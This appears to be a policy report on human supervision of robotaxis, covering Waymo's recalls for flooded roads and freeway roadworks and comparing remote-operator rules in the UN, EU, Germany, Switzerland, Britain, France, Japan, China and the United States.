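In the United States, NHTSA requires specified companies to report crashes under a standing order. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) considers these reports useful for spotting incidents but not for comparing risks. Early reports may be incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash. A crash-reporting order also doesn't cover a vehicle that enters a closed lane without hitting anything.

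Recalls partly fill this gap. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and provide a remedy even if nobody has crashed. For a robotaxi fleet, the remedy is usually new software or a limit on where the vehicles drive. Companies certify their own vehicles under federal law, so no federal authority has to re-approve them after the repair. The company reports on the recall's progress quarterly for two years and then annually for three. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on data monitoring and safety after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

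### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The ADS detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

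The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep its fleet off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, its internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, covering its driverless fleet. Waymo had not finished the permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May. NHTSA's acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required an amended report describing that remedy.

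The interim limits soon proved inadequate. On 20 May, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Atlanta and got stuck, according to Claims Journal (2026). The car reached the water before the National Weather Service issued an alert (Transport Topics, *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*). Waymo then suspended service in five cities.

The recall documents describe limits on weather and roads that had been in place since 20 April. Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from floods while it worked on how the ADS responds to them, and the limits could work only where Waymo knew that a flood was likely. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* instead blamed a failed software patch less than two weeks old.

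A live supervisor might have caught the fault sooner. Suppose the water in San Antonio was visible from 100 metres away. At 40 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop under full braking, which leaves 73 metres, or 4.1 seconds, for the supervisor to respond. A remote supervisor who responds in 1.8 to 2.8 seconds could have stopped the car if the danger was clear on the screen, and the car's own slowing would have allowed more time. A successful intervention would have saved the car and alerted Waymo to the fault.

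However, watching every car would have been an expensive way to get this warning. Waymo had roughly 70 assistants on duty and about 18 moving cars for each of them, so it would have needed some 1,300 supervisors, one per car. The ADS had already detected the water, so Waymo could instead have programmed it to stop and request help from one of the assistants.

One passenger's account from Atlanta is a better argument for live supervision. She told AJC (2026) that her Waymo pulled into a flooded church car park and an agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, it drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is accurate, the ADS may not have recognised the second flood, in which case it would not have requested help. A company could assign someone to watch a car for the rest of its trip after a problem like the first one, or to watch all its cars in a city during a storm,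 without watching the whole fleet every day.

### Whether one repair protects every vehicle

The main objection to in-service monitoring is that a company learns about a fault only after it has endangered or harmed someone. Defenders reply that one repair protects the whole fleet. Suppose a defect would cause 100 incidents a year. Supervisors who prevent half of them would leave 50 every year, while a company that finds and repairs the defect after the fifth incident would have five in total, provided the repair works.

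Waymo's recalls provide some evidence. Waymo described one of them, for driving into freeway construction zones, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Fault | First event listed | First measures | Recall decision | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | 25 September 2025 | Software update, 5–17 November | 2 December 2025 | A car passes a bus on 12 January 2026 after a wrong remote answer |
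| Entering floodwater | 20 April 2026 | Limits on weather and roads, the same day | 24 April 2026 | A car gets stuck in Atlanta on 20 May |
| Entering freeway roadworks | 11 April 2026 | Freeway restrictions, then software from 16 June | 8 June 2026 | Eleven closed-lane events from 1 October to 9 November |

The freeway case is the most worrying because the fault returned after a software repair. In April, six cars drove past closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation identified and handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software to recognise roadworks better and give them more weight, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

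Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026), the ban will remain until Waymo corrects the problem. Waymo also paused freeway trips in other states and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

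Eleven events occurred after the repair, so it clearly did not eliminate the fault, and the reply that one repair protects every vehicle is too optimistic here. The fleet had grown, though, so the repair may still have lowered the failure rate. To tell, outsiders would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly.

The events also came in groups. Three of the November cars entered the same closure on Highway 101. Because the cars share software, those following close behind may make the same mistake weeks before a repair is ready. Waymo could reduce this danger by closing a stretch of road on the fleet's maps as soon as one car enters roadworks. A supervisor could raise the alarm, but so could a program that compares the cars' positions with a list of planned closures.

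The objection is also slightly too strong, because none of the events listed in these recalls injured anyone. That was partly luck, since a passenger in the San Antonio car might have drowned. If one event in 50 causes a serious injury, the chance of at least one such injury is 2% in the first event and 18% over the first ten. A company that treats the first mild event as a warning can therefore prevent most of the harm. This is little help against a fault that could kill many people the first time it appears, so for such faults the company has to rely on validation and on limiting how many vehicles are exposed.

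### Withdrawing supervision in stages

Staged deployment limits that exposure. A company might start with a safety driver in every vehicle, then remove the drivers from a few vehicles in one district, and expand as evidence accumulates. Waymo uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads when it enters a new city, according to Paoletto.

A cautious company could use the rule of three to decide how quickly to expand. After *n* miles without a serious crash, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/*n* on the rate of serious crashes per mile. If the company drives another *n*/3 miles before its next review, it should expect no more than one serious crash in that distance, even if the true rate is as high as the bound. It can therefore increase its total mileage by a third between reviews, as long as no serious crash occurs. Starting from one million miles, it would reach about ten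 million after eight reviews and 100 million after 16. Strong evidence from simulation could justify larger steps.

Miles with a safety driver count towards *n* only if the developer works out what would have happened without the driver. For Tesla's supervised driver assistance, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends assessing the human and the automation as one system, with interventions and near misses as leading indicators.

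Removing the safety driver also removes the record of interventions, just when the company most needs to know about mistakes that the ADS doesn't detect. The company therefore needs another way to find these mistakes before the driver leaves, such as a program that searches the recordings after each trip. While drivers are still in the vehicles, the company can check whether the program finds the mistakes they caught. If the program misses many of them, the company isn't ready to remove the drivers, even if it has had few crashes.

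A company can also end supervision on some roads and continue it on others. Waymo's crash record gives little reason to put safety drivers back on its usual city streets, but its freeway record is a good reason to use them when it returns to freeways, at least until its cars have passed many closures correctly. Companies also have good reason to use safety drivers for a major software update, which they can test in a few vehicles before the rest receive it.

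Gradual release is harder to justify when the update repairs a dangerous fault, because vehicles that haven't received it keep running the old software. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus update, and the last of the 12 citations dates from three days before the installation was complete. Until each vehicle is updated, a company in this position could keep it off school routes when buses are running, or have someone watch it there.

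## What international rules and the laws of Europe and Asia require

The legal conditions for removing safety drivers from vehicles vary widely between countries. Switzerland requires an operator to monitor a driverless vehicle in real time, while Germany accepts a qualified person on call. The EU's approval rules let the manufacturer decide whether its vehicle needs human supervision. Countries can differ because the main road traffic treaty, which once required every vehicle to have a driver, now leaves the question to national law.

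### The driver in the Vienna Convention

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic commits its member countries to similar traffic rules so that people can drive across borders. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. It also covers people guiding animals, and in 1968 there was no reason to ask whether software could count as a driver.

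An amendment that took effect in 2016 allowed systems that influence how a vehicle drives if they meet UN technical rules or if the driver can override them or switch them off. The amendment helped makers of driver-assistance systems, but it was still written for vehicles with a driver.

In 2018 the UN forum responsible for the convention adopted a resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. The resolution describes a highly automated vehicle as one that, within its operational design domain (ODD), does not need a human to intervene as a fallback to ensure road safety. It recommends that the automated driving system (ADS) obey traffic rules, tolerate other people's errors, and reach a safe state if it cannot finish a trip. It does not recommend that anyone watch such a vehicle continuously, but because the resolution is only advice, it could not change Article 8.

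Article 34 bis changed the treaty so that the driver requirement is treated as met while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with the relevant technical rules and with national law on operation. The text, which appears in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), defines an ADS as a system that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control is much the same as the dynamic driving task. The United Nations treaty record dates the proposal to January 2021 and its acceptance to January 2022, and the article took effect that July.

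The United Nations describes this in its explanatory memorandum as "deeming" the driver requirement to be satisfied. The article does not make the software a driver. It also does not assign the driver's other duties, such as helping injured people after a crash, so national law has to give them to someone.

The article also applies only in the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets. If a robotaxi drives from Basel into Germany, its Swiss permission does not satisfy the driver requirement in Germany.

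Article 34 bis neither requires nor forbids supervision. A member country that requires someone to watch a fully automated vehicle is therefore making its own choice. Japan's position is less clear because it belongs to the older Geneva Convention of 1949, which also requires a driver and has no equivalent article. Mainland China applies neither convention.

### Remote support in the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 sets the kind of technical rules that Article 34 bis refers to. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) calls them "uniform international safety requirements". They are uniform for the vehicle but leave the work of its remote staff largely undefined. According to UNECE's *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, a proposal for the next version, the draft regulation referred to remote functions 19 times but defined only remote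 termination, which means remotely disabling an ADS feature until someone lifts the ban.

The drafting group could not agree on definitions for the other terms. Under proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" would mean the same thing in the regulation. Both would cover cases in which the ADS needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task.

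This explanation is hard to accept as written. Tactical functions such as choosing a lane are part of the dynamic driving task, so an ADS that needs help with them is arguably not performing the whole task. The explanation makes sense only if the human supplies information and the ADS still makes the decision, which is the criterion Shi and colleagues propose for remote assistance.

The regulation is clearer about who must be ready to take over. It distinguishes features that rely on a "fallback user" from those that do not, which it calls ADSF-2. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) explains that an ADSF-2 feature has no fallback response that needs such a user, even when people are in the vehicle. When the feature leaves its ODD, it must aim to stop the vehicle in a safe place where traffic rules allow it. A manufacturer can therefore seek approval for a robotaxi without promising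 that anyone will be ready to drive it.

Remote staff may still help the manufacturer meet other requirements. For example, when a police officer is directing traffic at a junction where the signals have failed, the ADS must have a strategy for detecting and responding to the officer's instructions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, guidance the UK proposed in April 2026 would let the manufacturer use remote intervention for this, or let the officer drive the vehicle. Without an agreed definition of remote intervention, authorities have no common basis for deciding how fast a remote worker must answer, or what the vehicle should do if nobody answers.

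According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, human-factors specialists warned the UN's vehicle experts in 2021 not to assume that remote handling is a viable backup when an ADS runs into problems. They also wanted a separate safety case for each use of remote support. The San Francisco blackout later showed that their concern about remote backup was justified.

In October 2026 the UK offered a way forward in a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. It sorts remote support into four categories:

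- remote termination, which disables an ADS feature;
- remote fleet management, in which a person observes without performing any of the driving task;
- remote assistance, in which a person provides information while the ADS keeps driving;
- remote driving, in which a person performs the driving task from a distance.

The UK wants countries to agree on the categories first, then write definitions and add them to the regulation without creating new requirements. Requirements for how an ADS performs when expected remote support does not arrive might follow later. This order is understandable because countries are unlikely to agree on how good remote assistance must be until they agree on what it is. But it means the first version of the regulation will probably apply for some years without a specific rule for the situation that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco. The new drafting group planned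 to hold its first session in The Hague in December 2026.

None of the four categories quite describes a person who watches one vehicle from a control room, ready to stop it at once. Like a fleet manager, that person would observe the vehicle, but stopping it would go beyond observing. A country that wanted to require real-time remote supervision would have to write its own definition of the job.

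### What EU approval rules require of an operator

The European Commission defines an optional role for a remote intervention operator, who is included only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept" and "shall not drive" the vehicle. The same conditions apply to an operator inside the vehicle. Either operator can switch the ADS on or off, ask it to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, change the route or stopping points, and help passengers. The remote operator may do these things only when it is safe to do them remotely.

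If the manufacturer's safety concept includes a remote operator, passengers must be able to call the operator over an audiovisual link. Cameras must show the operator the passenger compartment and the vehicle's surroundings, and the operator must be able to open a powered door remotely. The ADS must also record each request it sends to the operator and each input it receives, with the time, the position and the software version. An authority with legal access could use this record to count the requests, a figure that American companies withheld from Senator Markey. The regulation does not require anyone to publish the total.

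The rules allow almost no remote driving. If a person needs to move a vehicle that has no normal manual mode, for maintenance or after a minimal risk manoeuvre, its speed may not exceed 6 km/h. The person may use a remote control but must stay within ten metres of the vehicle and keep it in sight.

EU approval does not require an operator if the manufacturer can show that the vehicle is safe without one. This is the clearest legal example of validation replacing a person. However, the European Commission limits most such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year across the EU. It lifted the limit in March 2026 only for vehicles that park themselves. The limit reduces the number of people exposed to any fault that validation missed.

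Because member states still decide how approved vehicles may operate, a vehicle approved without any remote operator may need one in Germany.

### Whether the AI Act adds a duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act of 2024 seems to require human oversight of driverless vehicles. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. They must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, and stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure. An ADS that steers a two-tonne car among pedestrians is an obvious candidate for the high-risk category.

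But Article 14 does not apply directly to approved vehicles. An annex to the act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws among older product laws that have their own approval systems. Article 2 exempts AI covered by these laws from nearly all of the act, including Article 14.

The act applies to vehicles indirectly. Article 109 amends the 2019 regulation that empowers the European Commission to write rules for automated driving. When the Commission adopts new rules on AI used as a safety component, it must take into account the act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. This duty falls on the Commission, not on robotaxi companies today. The Commission does not have to consider the act's separate duty for users of high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it.

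Article 14 requires oversight that suits a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so taking it into account would not necessarily mean requiring someone to watch each vehicle. A system designed to drive without a human could reasonably need different oversight from one that advises a doctor. EU approval rules already give passengers a way to request a stop, which meets part of what Article 14 describes. But an empty robotaxi has no passenger to make that request, so the Commission might at least have to consider whether someone outside should always be able to stop it.

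The Commission has not yet given an answer. The recitals of its March 2026 amendment, which explain the reasons for it, do not mention the AI Act, and the amendment adds no general duty of human oversight. In *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) considers the fit between German liability law and the new AI rules one of the main unsettled questions for the market. Even so, Article 14 of the AI Act does not currently impose a legal duty to supervise robotaxis.

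### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. Every such vehicle needs a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the autonomous driving function and approve manoeuvres while the vehicle is operating. The vehicle must signal when something is wrong, and the supervisor must then respond, but the act does not require the supervisor to watch the vehicle continuously.

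If cones block the lane and the robotaxi can get past only by breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor decides whether to release the manoeuvre. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. The supervisor must switch off the driving function when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and contact the passengers once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition.

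The detailed rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance last amended in May 2026. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the fleet, must act as technical supervisor or appoint one. The supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's qualification in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, training from the manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. The ordinance treats anyone with more than three penalty points on the register as not reliable enough for the role.

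The supervisor may delegate work to assistants with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. An engineering degree may well help someone understand a failed power supply, but it is much less obvious that it helps them decide whether a car can safely pass some cones.

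Germany sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but the keeper must prove that someone can switch off the driving function and authorise manoeuvres at all times throughout the operating area. If this is no longer assured, the authority must revoke its approval of the area. Supervisors therefore don't have to watch each vehicle constantly, but they must stay connected to it, so patchy mobile coverage could make a district harder to approve than difficult traffic would.

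The same ordinance has very different rules for test vehicles. To get a test permit for an autonomous driving function, the keeper must show how a reliable, on-site technical supervisor will monitor the vehicle continuously. Someone on site must also be able to override the system at any time. Test permits normally last up to four years, with extensions of two years, and the authority's general power to grant exceptions for testing does not cover these rules. German law therefore requires someone to watch the vehicle continuously while the evidence is still incomplete, but only requires a person on call once the vehicle is approved.

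Germany also requires more human involvement than the EU does after a vehicle has stopped. EU rules appear to let a vehicle leave its minimal risk condition after checking itself. Under the German ordinance, the technical supervisor must first investigate why the vehicle stopped and whether it needed to, and must document the result. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over manually until someone has repaired it. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the keeper's staff must get it off the road at once and examine the stored data afterwards. The German rules partly address Kröger and Brettin's complaint that EU law does not explain what to do when the cause of a stop remains.

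The technical supervisor is not normally a remote driver. Germany regulates remote driving in a separate ordinance, which was issued in July 2025 and took effect that December for a five-year trial. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, it permits technology that lets a person take control of a vehicle from a distance. A remote driver under this ordinance counts as the driver and must watch the road constantly. A company could use both schemes, with a supervisor to release manoeuvres and a remote driver for stretches that the ADS cannot handle, but it would have to satisfy both sets of rules.

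German companies have had little chance to show how well this works. The research service reports that manufacturers have not yet introduced Level 3 or Level 4 systems in significant numbers, although many cities are testing Level 4 public transport. According to the studies and industry statements it reviewed, the biggest obstacle is the lack of internationally harmonised rules and technical standards. A manufacturer that designs a vehicle and a control room around Germany's technical supervisor cannot be sure of selling them in other countries.

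Germany also requires a federal operating permit for the vehicle, and its keeper needs approval for the operating area from the authority responsible under state law. If the area crosses a state border, the authorities on both sides decide after consulting each other. If it includes motorways, the federal company that manages them is also involved. This gives people who know the roads a say in where the vehicles drive, but a robotaxi service for a city such as Hamburg, whose suburbs lie in neighbouring states, would have to go through the approval process more than once.

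If a German robotaxi injures someone, the keeper is liable even if not at fault, as with an ordinary car. The keeper's compulsory insurance must also cover the technical supervisor, who can be liable for a mistake. The research service considers victims well protected and thinks the harder problem is how insurers and manufacturers divide the cost.

### Switzerland's monitored routes

Switzerland's ordinance on automated driving took effect on 1 March 2025. It lets driverless vehicles use officially approved routes if an operator in the country monitors them in real time from a control centre and steps in when a vehicle reaches its limits. Among the European countries considered here, Switzerland comes closest to requiring real-time supervision of a vehicle that has already been approved.

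Remote supervisors react slowly, so the Swiss rule will protect better against dangers that develop gradually than against sudden ones. It also ensures that somebody notices a stranded vehicle that has not called for help. The rule suits the short, fixed routes on which Swiss operators run shuttles and deliveries, because one person can learn every junction.

Requiring the operator to be in Switzerland also lets Swiss authorities inspect the control centre and, after a crash, question the person who was on duty. Connection delay is a weaker reason for the requirement, because a control centre across the border in Freiburg would be closer to Basel than one in Geneva.

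The duty to monitor in real time also limits the size of a fleet, even without a fixed ratio of vehicles to operators, because one operator cannot monitor dozens of moving vehicles at once. Under Swiss law, the keeper is strictly liable for injuries, so a victim's compensation does not depend on the operator's presence.

### Britain's test and its licensed operators

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle is not self-driving if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass the act's self-driving test by promising that someone in a control room will catch the ADS's mistakes.

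Yet the act also provides for human oversight. If a journey has no "user-in-charge" (a person in the vehicle who could take over), a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. At first sight, Parliament has required human oversight of the vehicle while also requiring that nobody monitor it.

The two rules are compatible because the self-driving test covers driving, such as braking for a child, while the operator's responsibility covers events such as a breakdown, a passenger who falls ill or a car stuck in front of a fire station. An operator can detect many of these events with alarms and a phone line, without having someone watch the road. The act's definition does not rule out watching anyway, but the vehicle has to be safe enough without it.

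The distinction will be harder to maintain in practice. Suppose an operator's employee happens to be watching a robotaxi's camera feed and sees the vehicle driving slowly towards a flooded underpass. The employee has detected a problem during the journey, and the operator is responsible for responding. If operators employ people to look for such problems, those people will be doing something very close to monitoring, and the self-driving test is based on there being none. Operator licensing regulations can specify how much of this work a licensed operator must do. The government consulted on the wider framework in 2026 and had planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

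In the meantime, companies can apply for permits to carry passengers. In 2025 the government announced that it would bring these permits forward to spring 2026 so that companies could run small commercial pilots without a safety driver. The act allows permits for vehicles designed to travel autonomously and for vehicles on trial. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Cities therefore have some control over early services, although they do not assess the ADS.

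Under the government's code of practice, ordinary trials should have a safety driver or safety operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control. As in Germany, the call for continuous watching applies only before approval. If a vehicle crashes while driving itself, the insurer normally compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

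### France's authorised remote operators

France's main rules, issued in 2021, deal with automated road transport systems. A system includes the vehicles, the technical installations for remote intervention or safety, the predefined route or zone, and the rules for operation and maintenance. The safety demonstration has to cover all of these together, so a French operator cannot validate a vehicle without also accounting for the control room.

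Under French law, only an authorised person may intervene remotely. That person may switch the automated driving system (ADS) on or off, instruct the vehicle to carry out, change or abandon a manoeuvre, approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and change its route or stops. These powers go further than the EU's definition, which mentions confirming a manoeuvre that the ADS has proposed while the vehicle is at a standstill. French law treats these actions as instructions to the ADS, which carries out the movement.

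The national rules do not require operators to watch each vehicle continuously, nor do they set a general number of vehicles per operator. The level of supervision depends on the safety demonstration for each system. One person might be enough for several shuttles on a quiet industrial estate, while a bus that crosses tram lines might justify closer attention.

The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport (DGITM, 2024) gives a more detailed list of tasks, including monitoring the vehicle's condition, managing changes of operating mode, helping passengers, and communicating with emergency services and the operators of other infrastructure. Its guidance also distinguishes the operator who intervenes from a supervisor who checks that staff follow procedures, so the "supervisor" of a French service is not necessarily watching the road.

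French law also makes the manufacturer criminally responsible for deaths and injuries caused by a fault in the ADS while it is in control. Victims can claim compensation under the ordinary traffic accident law of 1985, which covers accidents involving motor vehicles whether or not anyone was driving.

### Japan's supervisor of specified automated operation

Japan has allowed Level 4 services since April 2023 under the name "specified automated operation". A company needs a permit from the public safety commission that oversees the prefecture's police. Before granting a permit, the commission must ask the mayors of the municipalities concerned for their views. The company must also appoint a supervisor of specified automated operation, who either rides in the vehicle or works remotely.

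A remote supervisor needs equipment that conveys images and sound from around the vehicle. While the vehicle is operating, the supervisor must monitor whether this equipment is working and act immediately to end the automated operation if it is not. This duty requires constant attention to the link with the vehicle, but not to every movement the vehicle makes. The supervisor is not the driver and has no general duty to brake for a pedestrian.

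The rule makes sense if the supervisor's main task begins after something has gone wrong. After a crash, the company must have someone who can call an ambulance, inform the police and send staff to the scene. A human driver would otherwise have these duties, and a supervisor who has lost the connection to the vehicle cannot perform them. A computer could check the connection more reliably than a person, but it could not take responsibility for what happens after a crash.

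The act sets no national ratio of vehicles to supervisors. Japan's first Level 4 service, in the town of Eiheiji, was designed for one person to supervise three small electric vehicles, which travel at no more than 12 km/h on a former railway line. At that speed, a vehicle covers six metres in 1.8 seconds, so even a remote supervisor who happened to be watching could prevent some collisions. Companies can infer very little from this about how many robotaxis one person could supervise in Tokyo traffic. If someone is injured, the company operating the vehicle is liable unless it can prove, among other things, that it took due care and that the vehicle had no defect.

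### China's city rules and its remote ratio

China has no single national law for driverless services, and cities write many of the rules. Shenzhen adopted one of the first city laws in 2022. The law requires a driver in vehicles with conditional or high automation. A "fully automated" vehicle may drive without one, but only in areas and on roads that the traffic police have designated. If such a vehicle is responsible for a crash while it has no driver, its owner or manager pays first and can then seek to recover the money from the manufacturer.

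Beijing reduced supervision in stages. Companies first moved the safety officer from the driver's seat to the front passenger seat, then to the back, and finally out of the vehicle to a remote post. This let the city stop at several points if the results were poor. But someone in the back seat cannot reach the brake pedal and may have little more than an emergency button, so the middle stages provided less protection than having a person on board suggests.

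In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued national guidelines for commercial services. They allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety officers instead of people on board, if the city government agrees and the taxis stay in designated areas. There must be at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles. Other passenger services covered by the guidelines keep a driver or safety officer on board.

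A required ratio is easy for an inspector to check but expensive to meet. If Waymo's whole fleet had been on the road in February 2026, a ratio of one person for every three vehicles would have required 1,000 people on duty instead of about 70. Keeping 1,000 posts filled day and night takes at least 4,200 people working 40 hours a week.

Three vehicles are also too many for one person to watch continuously. In the earlier example of the robotaxi heading for a trench, cutting the screens from five to three raises the supervisor's chance of looking at the right one in time to between 55% and 72%. That still leaves at least a quarter of such mistakes uncaught, even if the supervisor recognises the danger at a glance and never gets tired. However, the ratio is far stricter than necessary if staff only have to answer requests.

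Remote supervision also depends on vehicles staying connected. At one remote safety officer for every three vehicles, the robotaxis that stopped in Wuhan would have had at least 34 officers assigned to them, but none could have helped remotely if the vehicles had lost their connection.

China's 2026 national standard covers the safety of the ADS and gives the country a common technical basis that the city rules lacked. Because a product standard does not by itself determine how many people a service must employ, the staffing rules for operations still matter. The authorities also control the number of vehicles directly. For example, they stopped issuing new Level 4 permits after the events in Wuhan.

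### The rules compared

The table covers approved or permitted services, not tests. The last column shows who normally has to compensate an injured person first.

| Law | Who must be available | Continuous watching | Vehicles per person | What the person may do | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU approval rules | An operator, only if the safety concept needs one | No | No limit | Confirm manoeuvres, request a stop; may not drive | Left to national law |
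| Germany | A technical supervisor | No, but always reachable | No limit | Release manoeuvres, switch off the ADS | Keeper |
| Switzerland | An operator in the country | Yes | As many as one person can monitor in real time | Step in from a control centre | Keeper |
| Britain | A licensed operator, if nobody on board could take over | Not for the driving | No limit in the act | Detect and respond to problems | Insurer |
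| France | An authorised remote operator, as the system's safety demonstration requires | Depends on the system | Depends on the system | Order, change or stop manoeuvres | Insurer of the vehicle |
| Japan | A supervisor, on board or remote | Of the remote equipment | No national limit | End the operation, respond to crashes | Operating company |
| China | A safety officer, who may be remote for fully automated taxis | Varies by city | At most three for such taxis | Varies by city | Owner or manager, in Shenzhen |

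## What United States federal, state and city rules require

In the United States, no national authority approves a driverless vehicle before it enters service. Federal law governs how manufacturers build vehicles, states govern how people use them on the road, and cities have whatever powers their state leaves them. Whether anyone must supervise a robotaxi therefore depends mainly on the state.

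### Why there is no federal approval to attach a condition to

Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can then sell them without NHTSA's approval. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledges that the agency's notices had focused more on the design of vehicles that might carry an ADS than on its performance.

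A robotaxi built from an ordinary car, with a steering wheel and pedals, can meet every federal safety standard, so there is no approval step at which NHTSA could require someone to watch the automated driving system. NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects afterwards and seek recalls.

Federal guidance from 2017, quoted in Mondaq's *The Trump Administration's Automated Vehicles Guidance Hits the Gas Pedal on Innovation*, leaves human drivers and most other aspects of operation to the states. This division was easy to apply when every driver was a person, but an ADS is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job, so a rule about its driving could be a federal or a state matter. Rules about control-room staff are easier to classify because they concern operation, and the federal government has so far left them to the states.

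Federal law also stops a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two standards are identical. No federal standard covers how an ADS drives, so California can demand evidence about it. If NHTSA adopts such a standard, companies may have grounds to challenge parts of California's review.

Cities usually have little control over driverless vehicles. A 2017 Texas law forbids cities in the state from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. In California, a company must tell local authorities in writing on which roads and at what hours its vehicles will operate, but it doesn't need their consent.

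### Exemptions and new federal standards

A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may fail standards written for human drivers. If it does, its manufacturer needs an exemption, which is the closest federal law comes to approving a driverless service. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency publishes the application, invites comments, and decides whether an exemption would serve the public interest and meet one of four legal grounds. One ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as vehicles that meet all the standards.

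NHTSA may attach terms to an exemption. It used to do so rarely, and any terms stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. Since June 2025, it has instead issued an initial "operational authorization" for vehicles with an ADS, based on what the ADS can do at the time. It then changes the terms as the technology improves or safety problems appear. In July 2026, NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under this kind of oversight, according to Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*.

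The terms of an exemption could, for example, require someone to watch each exempted vehicle during its first months, and NHTSA could drop the condition once the company had enough evidence. But NHTSA can set such terms only for vehicles that need an exemption. Waymo's vehicles with ordinary controls don't need one, even though nobody uses the steering wheel on a driverless trip.

NHTSA is also changing the standards so that fewer vehicles will need exemptions. In March 2026 it proposed to stop requiring a gear display, windscreen wipers and a defroster in vehicles with an ADS and no manual controls. In April it proposed a fixed place for the tyre information label in vehicles with no driver's side, and in June it proposed to clarify how the braking standard applies to vehicles without manual controls. Each proposal is reasonable, since wipers, for example, do little for safety in a vehicle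 where nobody has to see the road. However, NHTSA can attach operating terms to an exemption, and it cannot set terms this way when a manufacturer no longer needs one.

A federal standard for driving performance could partly fill this gap. NHTSA began work on one in March 2026, and Fischer reports that a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia supports the work. Under federal law, a standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms, and manufacturers must be able to use its tests to confirm that their vehicles comply. A requirement to stop for a pedestrian at a given speed fits these criteria well. It would be much harder to write an objective vehicle test for whether a company employs enough remote assistants, so even a finished standard might leave staffing to the states.

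### Federal guidance and bills in Congress

NHTSA's current guidance, *Automated Driving Systems*, dates from 2017 and takes what the agency calls a "nonregulatory approach". In July 2026, NHTSA opened a docket for public comments on a replacement. According to *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*, the agency will release draft chapters as they become ready, take comments on each, and then combine them.

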